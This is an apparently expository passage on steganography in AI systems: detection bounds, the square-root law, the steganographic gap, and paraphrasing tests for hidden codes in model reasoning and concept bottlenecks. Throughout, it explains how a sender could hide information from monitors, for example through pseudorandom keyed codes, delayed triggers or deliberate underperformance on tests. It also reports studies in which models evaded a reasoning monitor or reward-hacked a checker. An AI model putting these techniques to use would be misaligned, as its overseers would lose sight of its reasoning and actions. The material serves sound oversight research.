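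A designer could reduce this risk by taking the sender and receiver from different model families. In the experiments with numbers, using different families removed most of the effect. It may help less with a text bottleneck. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

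## Why reading the messages may not reveal hidden information

A monitor who suspects a shared code can look for it in the messages but may not find it. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) describes a General Electric employee who, in 2018, emailed himself a picture of a sunset that contained 40 hidden files. The picture looked innocent, and the company's intrusion detection system did not flag it. Statistical tests can detect differences that no reader would notice, but some limits apply to every possible test, and others apply only to tests that a real computer could finish.

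### Detection as a choice between two distributions

Suppose ordinary messages follow a probability distribution *P*_C, and messages from a sender who is hiding information follow *P*_S. The monitor sees a message and must decide which distribution it came from. It accuses an ordinary sender with probability α (a false alarm) and clears a sender who is hiding information with probability β (a miss).

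Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures how well a code hides by the *relative entropy* between the two distributions,

*D*(*P*_C‖*P*_S) = Σ *P*_C(*m*) log₂ [*P*_C(*m*) / *P*_S(*m*)],

where the sum runs over all messages *m*. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Processing a message cannot increase the relative entropy, much as it cannot add information about the input. A test is a kind of processing, because it turns each message into a verdict of "ordinary" or "hiding". The verdict is "ordinary" with probability 1 − α for an ordinary sender and β for a hiding one. If the relative entropy between the messages is at most ε, the same must hold for the verdicts:

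(1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α)/β] + α log₂ [α/(1 − β)] ≤ ε.

For a test with no false alarms, α is zero and this becomes log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, or β ≥ 2^(−ε). The bound holds for any test, whether a person, a language model or a statistical program runs it.

Take a text bottleneck in which one sentence has two equally acceptable wordings. An ordinary sender uses the first wording 60% of the time. A hiding sender uses the choice to pass one random-looking bit per text, so it uses each wording half the time. The relative entropy is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits, so a test with no false alarms misses at least 98% of the time. (It actually misses every time, since ordinary senders use both wordings. The bound is only a minimum.)

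Relative entropy adds up over independent messages. Ten messages give a total of 0.29 bits, and a monitor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm will still miss at least 70% of hiding senders. After 1,000 messages the total is 29 bits, and the bound no longer protects the sender. The monitor can then detect the hiding by counting how often the first wording appears. It expects about 600 uses and finds about 500, a gap more than six times the typical random variation.

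### Messages that match exactly

If ε is zero, which is called perfect security, the two distributions are identical and α + β = 1 for every test. The monitor then does no better by reading the messages than by tossing a coin.

The sender in the example could do this by encoding its hidden bits so that the first wording still appears 60% of the time. This only slightly reduces the information each choice carries, from 1 bit to 0.97. The sender can continue indefinitely, so the hidden information grows in proportion to the number of messages.

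A sender normally has to know a distribution to match it. Ryabko and Ryabko, in *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, show an exception. If ordinary messages are independent draws from a single source, every order of the same messages is equally likely, so a sender can hide information in the order without knowing the source. Few real sources are like this. In text, for example, each word depends on the words before it. In a bottleneck, the messages also follow the order of the inputs, so the monitor may be able to check their order.

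Researchers who study hidden messages in pictures generally regard perfect security as out of reach. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) notes that nobody knows the exact statistics of digital media, so all practical schemes are imperfect. This is a good argument for photographs, which record the physical world, but a weaker one for text written by a language model, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The model therefore has access to the information that someone hiding a message in a photograph lacks, though it may not be able to use it.

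### Monitors with limited computing power

Cachin's bound covers monitors with unlimited time. Real monitors can fail even when the two distributions differ, because finding the difference may take too much computation. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, a sender can hide messages so well that no efficient monitor does noticeably better than guessing. A monitor is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the secret key.

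The definition gives the monitor every advantage except the key. The monitor knows the distribution of ordinary messages, the hiding method and the conversation so far, and may even choose the text that the sender has to hide. The result rests on four assumptions:

- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this, but nobody has proved it.
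- The sender and receiver share a secret key.
- The sender can draw fresh samples of what it might ordinarily have said next.
- Ordinary messages vary enough that there is often a plausible alternative.

The proof compares two versions of the code. In both, the sender chooses from messages it could ordinarily have sent, and a rule the receiver knows gives each one a hidden meaning.

1. If the rule were completely random, the messages would have exactly the ordinary distribution, and no test could detect them.
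2. The actual rule is only pseudorandom. A short key generates it, but to anyone without the key it looks random.
3. A monitor who could detect the actual code could therefore tell a pseudorandom rule from a random one, and the first assumption implies that no efficient method can do this.

In a longer version from 2009, Hopper and colleagues show that one-way functions and the ability to sample are also necessary. Sampling is necessary because any program that hides information in messages that pass as ordinary can itself be used to produce ordinary messages. They also show that a method that works for any source, and learns about it only by sampling, needs about 2ᵏ samples to hide *k* bits in one block of messages, or about a million samples for 20 bits.

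Hopper and colleagues call sampling the weakest point of their constructions in practice. A person who has just written a sentence cannot write a second version independent of the first. Running a language model again from the same prompt produces one, so a text bottleneck easily meets the condition that people find hardest to meet.

The need for a shared secret key is a bigger obstacle to hiding information, because an overseer who holds the weights of both sender and receiver also holds any secret stored in them, though perhaps without being able to recognise it. However, *Public-Key Steganography*, by von Ahn and Hopper, gives a protocol for parties who have never met or exchanged a secret. The protocol depends on computational assumptions, because the task is impossible against a monitor with unlimited computing power.

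These theorems prove that undetectable codes exist, but not that training will find one. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, for example, the monitor missed the code, but changing the applicants' nationality exposed it.

### The square-root law

A sender who imitates ordinary messages imperfectly can hide much less information than one who imitates them perfectly. According to the *square-root law*, an imperfect imitator can hide only about √*n* bits in *n* messages before detection becomes likely.

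Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a simple version, which fits the example of the two wordings. Suppose the sender hides bits in only *m* of its *n* texts and writes the rest normally. In those *m* texts the first wording appears 50% of the time, where the monitor expects 60%, so its total falls short by about 0.1 × *m*. Chance alone makes the total vary by about 0.49 × √*n*. The monitor can detect the sender once the shortfall clearly exceeds this variation:

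| Texts | Hidden bits | Expected shortfall | Typical random variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 49 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 49 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 490 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 490 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 490 | 20 |

With a hundred times as many texts, the sender can hide only ten times as much at the same risk.

The same relation follows from relative entropy. If the sender alters a small fraction δ of its messages, the relative entropy per message is roughly proportional to δ², because relative entropy has its minimum of zero at δ = 0, where its slope is also zero. Over *n* messages, the total is roughly proportional to *n*δ². To keep that total constant, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the number of altered messages, *n*δ, grows only as √*n*.

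*The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for sources in which each element depends on the one before, provided the sender makes its changes independently. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved a version for noisy radio links. If the sender tries to transmit much more than √*n* bits, either the monitor detects the signal or the receiver cannot decode it reliably. The monitor only has to measure the signal's average power and doesn't need to know the code.

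When the receiver gets the messages without noise, the limit is slightly higher, at about √*n* log *n* bits, because the sender can also convey information by choosing which messages to alter. Vlasov tested both formulas by hiding data in two large sets of JPEG images, using the best methods then available. Detectability stayed roughly constant when the hidden data grew with the square root of the number of pixels, and the formula with the logarithm also appeared to hold.

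The law tightly limits large leaks but does little to prevent small ones. As in Moskowitz and Kang's example, the capacity is zero, but the total number of leaked bits keeps growing as the sender writes more texts. In the table, a sender with a million texts can leak 1,000 bits, enough for seven 128-bit keys, while the monitor does hardly better than guessing.

### When the law fails

The law holds only when the sender's imitation is imperfect. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) studies a broad class of noisy channels in which the transmitter sends a fixed "off" signal when it has no message. It shows that the hidden information can grow in proportion to *n* if some mixture of the other signals produces the same output distribution as "off", and only as √*n* otherwise.

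The sender can also avoid the law by controlling what counts as normal. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work on a transmitter that sends noise whenever it has no message. The monitor then cannot tell noise from messages, and the sender can still transmit at its full rate. A trained network could have the same advantage. If its messages already contained a code when monitoring began, the code would be part of the normal pattern.

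The monitor also has to know the ordinary distribution precisely. If it estimates how often the first wording appears from 1,000 clean texts, it will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. A sender who hides a bit in every tenth text shifts the frequency by only 1 point, which is within that error. Reading more of the sender's texts will not help, because the error is in the monitor's baseline. The sender can therefore hide 100,000 bits in a million texts with little risk, even though that amount stands out by a factor of 20 in the table.

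*Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) mentions another exception. In channels that use the timing of messages in a queue, a long enough key allows hidden information to be sent at a constant rate. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises some skepticism about the law, because researchers disagree about which models of hiding are realistic.

### What samples can certify

An overseer who cannot recognise a code might still try to measure the total leakage by collecting inputs and messages. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on all methods of doing so. Take any procedure that uses *N* samples to compute a lower bound on the mutual information, and suppose the bound is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution. If *N* is at least 50, then with at least 96% probability the procedure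 will report no more than

2 ln *N* + 5 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With the 11,788 photographs in CUB, it will report at most about 34 bits. To certify that a bird encoder was using all 112 bits of its hard concepts, an overseer would need about 6 quadrillion photographs.

The reason is similar to the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people will probably include two with the same birthday. Suppose an overseer collects *N* messages and no two are alike. The sender may be choosing from an enormous set of possible messages or from only a few hundred times *N*², because repeats would be rare either way. A procedure that has to be correct in both cases cannot report more than the entropy of the smaller set, which is about 2 ln *N* plus a constant.

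Methods that make assumptions about the distribution can report more mutual information than methods that make none. McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. It gives realistic values in their experiments, but it comes with no guarantee.

The limit may not be a serious problem for an overseer, because a proven leak of 34 bits would already be alarming. Any lower bound above zero is enough to show that a model leaks. The digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues met this standard, because a predictor told odd digits from even ones using concepts that should have contained no information.

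An overseer usually wants to show that leakage is small, which requires an upper bound. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) provides one for variables with few possible values. Its worst-case formula requires about 265,000 samples to measure how much one yes-or-no slot reveals about one yes-or-no fact, to within 0.1 bits and with 95% confidence. The required sample size grows with the product of the two variables' numbers of possible values, so the method is impractical for a message with 2¹¹² possible forms.

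Even a correct upper bound can mislead, for a reason that has nothing to do with the number of samples. Compare two senders that each have one spare yes-or-no slot:

- A *noisy sender* fills the slot by tossing a coin.
- A *coding sender* uses the slot to report whether the bird is over sea or land, but flips some of the answers according to a pseudorandom sequence that the receiver can reproduce from a shared key.

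Anyone without the key sees a yes in each slot half the time, over both sea and land. An efficient program for estimating leakage will therefore report about zero bits for both senders. This is correct for the noisy sender, and for the coding sender if the reader has no key, but a receiver with the key gets one full bit from each of the coding sender's messages. Any efficient test that certified the noisy sender as safe would also certify the coding sender. More data would help only a monitor who could try every possible key, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

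An overseer can therefore use samples to prove that a sender leaks information, but not to prove that it doesn't, unless the overseer has some other reason to rule out a key.

### Applying these results to concept bottlenecks

All the detection results compare a suspect sender with an ordinary one, but nobody knows what an ordinary sender would write in a concept bottleneck. An overseer could train a second encoder as a reference, but two encoders with different random starting points make different mistakes even when neither is hiding information.

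In some cases, the overseer can check the messages against true concept labels instead. Suppose a bird encoder with hard concepts has an ordinary error rate of exactly 3%, and that its errors are independent. Over all the photographs in CUB, it fills about 1.32 million slots and gets about 39,600 wrong, give or take 200. If it added 200 deliberate errors, a monitor who counted errors and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would notice only about a quarter of the time. The placement of those 200 errors can carry at most about 2,800 bits. Without a monitor, the ceiling for this error rate is 21.8 bits per photograph, or about 257,000 bits in total. Because of the square-root law, counting errors thus cuts the amount the encoder can safely send to about 1% of the ceiling.

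A more capable sender could get around this by replacing its accidental errors with deliberate ones. The error rate would stay at 3%, and the sender could approach the full 21.8 bits per photograph. This would require identifying the true concepts more accurately than its record suggests. The monitor could then detect the code only from the pattern of errors, for instance if they were no more common in poor light than in good light. With a key and enough information about the usual pattern, the sender could imitate that pattern too.

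Labels help less with text, because text has no list of true values to check against. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a word choice that encodes hidden information can look like ordinary variation.

The paired-input rule does not require an ordinary sender, because it compares one sender's messages about two inputs that share the same true concepts. This let Farquhar and colleagues expose the loan code without knowing what an honest summary would look like. Their test also relied on the receiver's decisions.

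A pseudorandom code can still defeat a comparison of the messages alone if the sender is allowed some randomness. Without randomness, a single matched pair with different messages proves a violation, though the overseer still has to find such a pair.

The cryptographic results matter most for senders that hide information deliberately or learn to do so when trained against a monitor. Ordinary training rewards a code for being useful to the receiver, not for looking random, so accidental leakage usually leaves patterns that a simple classifier can find. Training against a monitor can change this, as in Chu and colleagues' image translation experiment, where the surviving signal was too faint to see. An overseer who uses a leakage test in training may therefore produce a sender that passes the test but still leaks.

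## Tests that compare what different readers get from a message

A code has to be useful to the receiver, however well the sender disguises it. If a message helps the receiver more than it helps a reader without the code, an overseer can measure the difference without knowing what an ordinary message looks like. This requires a measure of information that depends on who is reading.

### What a limited reader can extract

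Mutual information doesn't depend on the reader. An encrypted letter contains as much information about its writer's plans as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of the information that a reader with limited computing power can use.

Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods a reader can use. Each method *f* takes a message *m* and assigns a probability *f*[*m*](*y*) to every possible value of the quantity *y* that the reader wants to know. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average loss that any of these methods achieves:

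*H*_𝒱(*y*|*m*) = min_*f* E[−log₂ *f*[*m*](*y*)].

*H*_𝒱(*y*) is the same quantity for a reader who has no message. The *usable information* is the difference:

*I*_𝒱(*m*→*y*) = *H*_𝒱(*y*) − *H*_𝒱(*y*|*m*).

The set must include methods that ignore the message, so usable information is never negative. If the set includes every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

In Debot and Marra's task, the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is true. If each concept is true half the time, independently of the other, the two together contain 1 bit about the answer, but a linear predictor can use none of it. Adding a third slot that is 1 when both concepts are true provides no new information. But a linear predictor can now compute the answer by adding the two concepts and subtracting twice the third slot, so the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

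Computation can create usable information, although the data-processing inequality means it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a linear reader may find little usable information even when the total information is high.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that if the reader's methods are simple enough, the error of an estimate from *N* samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. But the estimate holds only for that reader, so it doesn't measure what a receiver with a secret key could extract.

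### The steganographic gap

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference between readers as a test. It compares the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted reader that has similar abilities but doesn't know the code. The overseer chooses a task with known answers and a scoring rule, such as accuracy. Both readers attempt the task with and without the message.

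If *U* is the best average score a reader can achieve, the receiver's gain from the message is

*I*_rec = *U*_rec(with message) − *U*_rec(without message),

and the trusted reader's gain, *I*_sen, has the same form. The *steganographic gap* is

Δ = *I*_rec − *I*_sen.

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

Δ / *I*_rec = 1 − *I*_sen / *I*_rec.

A normalised gap of 1 means the trusted reader gains nothing from the message, and 0 means it gains as much as the receiver. The normalised gap is negative if the trusted reader gains more than the receiver, and undefined if the receiver gains nothing.

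Take the earlier sender with three concepts, which makes three errors at once only over the sea and single errors only over land. The task is to tell sea from land, and all readers know the bird's true concepts:

| Reader | Accuracy without message | Accuracy with message | Gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, who knows the whole code | 50% | 65% | 15 points | – |
| Reader who knows only that three errors mean sea, and otherwise guesses land | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 0.67 |
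| Reader who treats all errors as accidents | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1 |

Cachin's detection problem is a special case. Suppose half of the messages come from a sender who is hiding information, the task is to identify those messages, and the receiver always succeeds. Anwar and colleagues prove that the normalised gap is then 1 minus the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that a hiding sender and an ordinary sender will send a message from the same set. This gap equals the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. In the earlier example of two wordings, with frequencies of 60% and 50%, the distance for one message is 0.1, so the gap is 0.9.

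With a perfect disguise the gap on this task is 1, but the overseer can't measure it without already knowing which messages hide something. Other tasks avoid this problem, such as a programming test that hidden hints help the receiver pass. The overseer can then see the effect in the receiver's score, even when the messages look completely ordinary. The gap also depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task, not on how much there is, so one decisive bit can produce a large gap and a long hidden message unrelated to the task produces none.

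### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues judged that language models were still poor at hiding their reasoning, so they planted codes of known strength. In most of their experiments, the same model wrote out its reasoning as the sender and then used that reasoning to answer as the receiver.

In one experiment, the model had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. The researchers trained an ordinary version, a version that replaced "heads" and "tails" with two codewords, and a version with four codewords. They then let one version read another's reasoning:

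| Receiver | Trusted reader | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Ordinary version | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Four codewords | Four codewords | about 0 |
| Two codewords | Ordinary version | 0.70 |

In the first row, the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points, so a gap of 0.92 means the ordinary version gained only about 4 points. The gap was 0.29 in one case and 0.70 in another, although the trusted reader faced two unfamiliar codewords in both. A reader who knows half of a code can probably guess much of the rest from context. The number of unknown codewords is therefore a poor guide to how well a reader will do, and Anwar and colleagues recommend measuring the reader's performance.

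The gap also rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the researchers put more of the words in a simple cipher before the trusted reader saw them. With a smaller model as the trusted reader, the gap was negative at low levels of encryption. The smaller model could do less on its own, so readable reasoning helped it more.

In a more realistic experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it solved programming problems and inserted a backdoor, a hidden function that a secret input activates. The readers had to find the secret input in the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for trusted readers based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards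 may have limited its performance.

Giving the trusted reader more computing time narrowed the gap. In the coin task, the researchers made it keep reasoning about the coded text until it reached a set length. The longer it reasoned, the more often it explicitly worked out what the codewords meant, so the improvement came from decoding the text.

They also trained a small model to rewrite the reasoning of the four-codeword version. They rewarded it for reducing the gap and penalized it if the receiver's answer changed. A rewriter can close the gap by destroying the code, which lowers the receiver's gain, or by translating it, which raises the trusted reader's. The penalty was meant to force translation, and it did. The trusted reader's gain rose substantially, the receiver kept its own, and the gap nearly disappeared. A rewriter trained without the reward for reducing the gap did not achieve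 this.

### The loan experiment with a public cue

The loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues is a harder case, because the summaries contained a forbidden fact without any agreed code. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on a similar task. They rewarded a positive tone for one nationality and a negative tone for the other, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, but the applicants' finances alone allowed only 70%, so its summaries must have conveyed more than the finances.

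The trusted reader was the same model before this training. With the summary, both readers predicted the loan decision correctly about 88% of the time. This was a gain of 11 percentage points for the receiver and 22 for the trusted reader, which had done worse without the summary, so the normalised gap was −1. The summary did not help either reader identify the applicant's nationality.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone was a public cue, not a secret code, because any capable model can tell a favourable summary from an unfavourable one. They think their model reached only the first of the two stages that Farquhar and colleagues observed.

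In a concept bottleneck, a summary whose tone depends on nationality breaks the paired-input rule, whether or not others can read the tone. The gap may not reveal this because it measures how much of a message's value the trusted reader misses. It can be zero or negative even when a lot of forbidden information gets through. An overseer who wants to know whether nationality affects the decision should still change the nationality and compare the results, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

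### When a gap of zero is misleading

Anwar and colleagues state three conditions for using their test:

- *The overseer can intercept and replay the message*, so that both readers can receive it separately.
- *The overseer can evaluate the readers' responses safely*, without letting them take irreversible actions.
- *The hidden information has an effect during the test.* A receiver that stores an instruction and acts on it a month later will show no gap.

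Most bottlenecks meet the first two conditions, because concept scores and texts are easy to store and replay and a label predictor can run offline. The third condition is doubtful when the sender is deliberate, because it may be waiting for a particular occasion.

The result also depends on the task. In one experiment, the cipher changed words but left numbers alone. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer a maths question, because the numbers were enough to solve it. But the gap rose sharply with the share of encrypted words when the task was to spot remarks about being tested that the researchers had inserted into the reasoning. An overseer who had tried only the maths task would have considered the same texts harmless.

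No finite list of tasks solves this problem completely. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any such list, a sender with a secret key can hide a bit that is irrelevant to every task on it, so the gap is zero for every task. Adding tasks still helps, because the hidden information must then be useless for the new tasks too to escape detection. If the list covers the decisions that could do serious harm, a sender that evades it can't use the code to improve those decisions under the conditions of the test.

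Test conditions may differ from real use. Suppose the sender hides the right answer to a yes-or-no question in its message, but reverses the answer whenever a certain light is on, which is half the time. If the receiver can't see the light during the test, the hidden bit is useless and the gap is zero, even though in real use the receiver sees the light and recovers the answer. For an AI agent, the light could be a web page or file that the test environment lacks.

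A weak trusted reader can also produce a gap when the message contains no code. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the message is a noisy measurement with nothing hidden in it, and a competent reader can use it to guess a yes-or-no fact correctly 69% of the time. A trusted reader who always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points. Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several trusted readers of different ability, since a gap that persists with capable readers is better evidence of a code.

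If the trusted reader is too capable, the comparison can also miss accidental leakage. In the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, a reader who took the two constant concepts at face value would learn nothing about whether a digit was odd, so the normalised gap would be 1. But if the trusted reader could train on the same scores, it would match the predictor and the gap would vanish, even though the scores leaked just as much. The trusted reader should therefore resemble the monitor whose understanding matters. Anwar and colleagues suggest using people, or models that approximate what people can understand.

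Finally, the receiver may deliberately do badly on the task to hide its advantage. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because a receiver that ignored the message would look suspicious, and one that tried to match the trusted reader would have to know how good that reader was. The overseer can make the deception harder by keeping the trusted reader's identity secret or by using several trusted readers. Even then, a measured gap of zero is evidence against a hidden message only if the receiver tried to do well.

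### Rewriting the message

A simpler test needs no second reader. The overseer changes the form of a message, keeps its meaning, and checks whether the receiver still performs as well. A large drop suggests that the receiver was relying on something other than the meaning. (Rewriting can also serve as a defence.)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this test to the natural language autoencoder. They shuffled the bullet points in its texts, paraphrased the texts and translated them into French, then measured how well the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from each altered version. Each change reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. If the texts had contained a code that depended on the order of points or the choice of English words, these changes should have made reconstruction much worse.

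Two other changes, summarising each text in two or three sentences and rewriting it to make it coherent, did reduce the quality substantially. The drop may also have grown late in training. But a short summary leaves out details, and the coherence rewrite removed contradictory claims, so both discarded ordinary content along with any code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore do not regard the drop as clear evidence of a code.

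The reconstructor seems to use some of the contradictory claims even though they are false. When the researchers deleted individual claims, deleting a true one harmed reconstruction most on average, but deleting a false claim related to the subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. For example, a text might say that a passage mentions a particular royal chronicle when the passage is about Korean historical records in general. A reader who believes this claim will be misled about the passage, but the reconstructor can use it to identify the topic. Paraphrasing would not expose this mild mismatch between what a text says and what it conveys, because a good paraphrase keeps the false claim. The effect was noisy, and a person who reads the texts for their themes would get much of the same information.

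Anwar and colleagues tested how well rewriting removes known codes. They trained a language model to convey nationality in loan summaries in six ways: two through layout, two through wording or grammar, and two through content, such as which facts the summary stressed. The receiver decoded all six perfectly. Another model then rewrote the summaries either lightly or heavily. The light rewrite used a prompt adapted from one of Anthropic's tests, and the heavy rewrite used instructions to disrupt every possible code.

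| Where the code was | Receiver's accuracy, original | After light rewriting | After heavy rewriting | Gap on original texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (code 1) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Layout (code 2) | 100% | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| Wording | 100% | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Grammar | 100% | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Content (code 1) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Content (code 2) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

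Light rewriting fully removed only one code. Heavy rewriting disrupted all four codes in layout, wording and grammar, but barely affected the codes in content. This is unavoidable, because a rewriter that preserves the meaning also preserves a code carried in it.

Heavy rewriting also damaged the summaries. A model that compared them with the originals found errors or lost details in 16%, against about 3% after light rewriting. In one case, annual expenses were presented as monthly, a twelvefold error. On 2,000 ordinary summaries with no code, heavy rewriting reduced the share of correct rejections from 67% to 59%, probably because it removed or blurred figures that counted against the applicant. A drop in the receiver's performance could therefore come from lost facts.

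The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes but not always accurate. For the first layout code, the trusted reader did unusually badly because the summaries looked unlike those it had learned from. When the researchers let it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduces the gap from 52 percentage points to about 35. The size of a gap can thus depend on how much effort the overseer puts into improving the trusted reader's performance.

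### Training on rewritten reasoning

Replacing a model's reasoning while it works on a problem causes another difficulty, because unfamiliar text may distract it. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, found that simply asking a model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, reduced its accuracy on a maths benchmark by 7%. Roger therefore tested paraphrased reasoning by training on it:

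1. He collected 10,000 pieces of reasoning that led to correct answers on maths problems, written by an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. He took the base model, from before it had learned to reason this way, and trained one copy on the originals and another on the paraphrases.
4. He compared the two copies on new problems.

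If the original reasoning relied on a code in its wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse than the copy trained on the original text. The two did about equally well. Both needed the reasoning, because copies trained to answer without it, or to count to 3,000 first, performed poorly.

Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview and published the result in that model's system card in April 2026. The new test used 9,000 maths transcripts and a different paraphraser, and the scores were again very similar. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths reasoning. The transcripts came from an earlier version of the model that had completed most of its reinforcement learning.

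Equal scores could have other explanations:

- *The code survived the paraphrasing.* The copy trained on paraphrases could then learn it too. Roger tried to prevent this by having the paraphraser standardise the style and choose its words partly at random.
- *Neither copy learned the code.* The original model may have developed it over a long period of training, and several thousand examples may not be enough to teach it to a fresh copy.
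- *The code helped only during the original training.* Roger points out that it might have helped the model discover good reasoning that no longer needs the code.

Unequal scores would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have dropped necessary steps or used a style that is hard for the base model to learn. When Roger had the reasoning paraphrased in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, the results were slightly worse.

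These results are reasonable evidence that the two Claude models did not depend much on word choice or punctuation to solve maths problems. The six planted codes show that such a test can miss a code, but Anwar and colleagues created them deliberately, and codes that arise during training may be less robust. Loan summaries also allow more freedom in what to mention than a calculation does. The results are much weaker evidence about codes that a model would use only outside mathematics, since a model that solves equations in plain language could still use coded text to coordinate with an accomplice.

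### Why information is necessary but not sufficient

Comparing readers assumes that the message contains something to find. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examines when written reasoning can help a monitor at all. The monitor reads the question *x* and the model's written reasoning *z*, and tries to predict some property *y* of the model's output *o*, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. It does not see the output.

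Let δ be the increase in accuracy that the best possible monitor gets from the reasoning, compared with reading only the question. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*y*;*z*|*x*)),

with the information in nats. If the reasoning contains no information about cheating beyond what is in the question, no monitor can benefit from it. The requirement is weak, however. An increase of 20 percentage points needs at least 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits.

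Anthropic's system card gives a practical example of missing information. Researchers told several models to complete a harmful side task without being noticed while a monitor read their reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about 4 to 5% of the time, compared with 0 to 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Its advantage appeared when the models reasoned at length. Opus 4.6 then mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt, while Mythos Preview's reasoning stayed on the main task. A better decoder or a rewriting test would not help if the plan is absent from the text.

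Reasoning that strongly influences the output can still be uninformative about the property that matters. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues split the information as follows:

*I*(*o*;*z*|*x*) = *I*(*y*;*z*|*x*) + *I*(*o*;*z*|*y*,*x*).

The left side is how much the reasoning reveals about the whole output. On the right, the first term is how much it reveals about cheating, and the second is how much it reveals about the rest of the output. If a model uses its reasoning to choose an algorithm but decides whether to cheat without writing anything down, the left side may be large while the first term on the right is zero. Showing that a model needs its written reasoning therefore doesn't show that a monitor can detect misconduct from that reasoning.

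Even when the information is there, a real monitor may miss it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove that its accuracy differs from that of the best possible monitor by at most √(2ε), where ε is no greater than the sum of two errors:

- The *information gap* is how badly the monitor predicts the model's output from the reasoning. A secret code makes this error large.
- The *elicitation error* is how badly the monitor judges the property when it knows the output. A monitor that doesn't recognise cheating in a program will fail even if the reasoning is perfectly clear.

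More computing time or better instructions can reduce the elicitation error, but a large information gap requires a monitor that understands the particular model's reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect the elicitation error to dominate as long as models are poor at hiding their reasoning.

Researchers have also tried to make reasoning more informative through training. In one experiment, the program that checked a model's maths answers accepted any negative number as correct. The model was rewarded for passing this check and for satisfying a monitor, and it learned to write convincing reasoning and then submit a negative number. It did this less when it was also rewarded for how much information its reasoning contained about its output.

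The researchers calculate that reward by comparing the probability the model assigns to its output after its own reasoning with the average probability it assigns to the same output after 16 pieces of reasoning about the same question. The model is the only reader, so a text in a private code could receive as high a reward as a clear one. The reasoning remained highly legible in their experiments, but the reward does not ensure this. Rewarding usable information for a trusted reader would be safer, though a model trained that way might learn to satisfy that reader in particular.

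The information gap disappears if a copy of the model monitors it, because the copy predicts the output from the reasoning exactly as the original does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to write coded reasoning was its own best monitor. But a copy of a deceptive model may also conceal what it reads, so the overseer would need independent grounds for trusting the copy's reports.

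## Narrowing the channel

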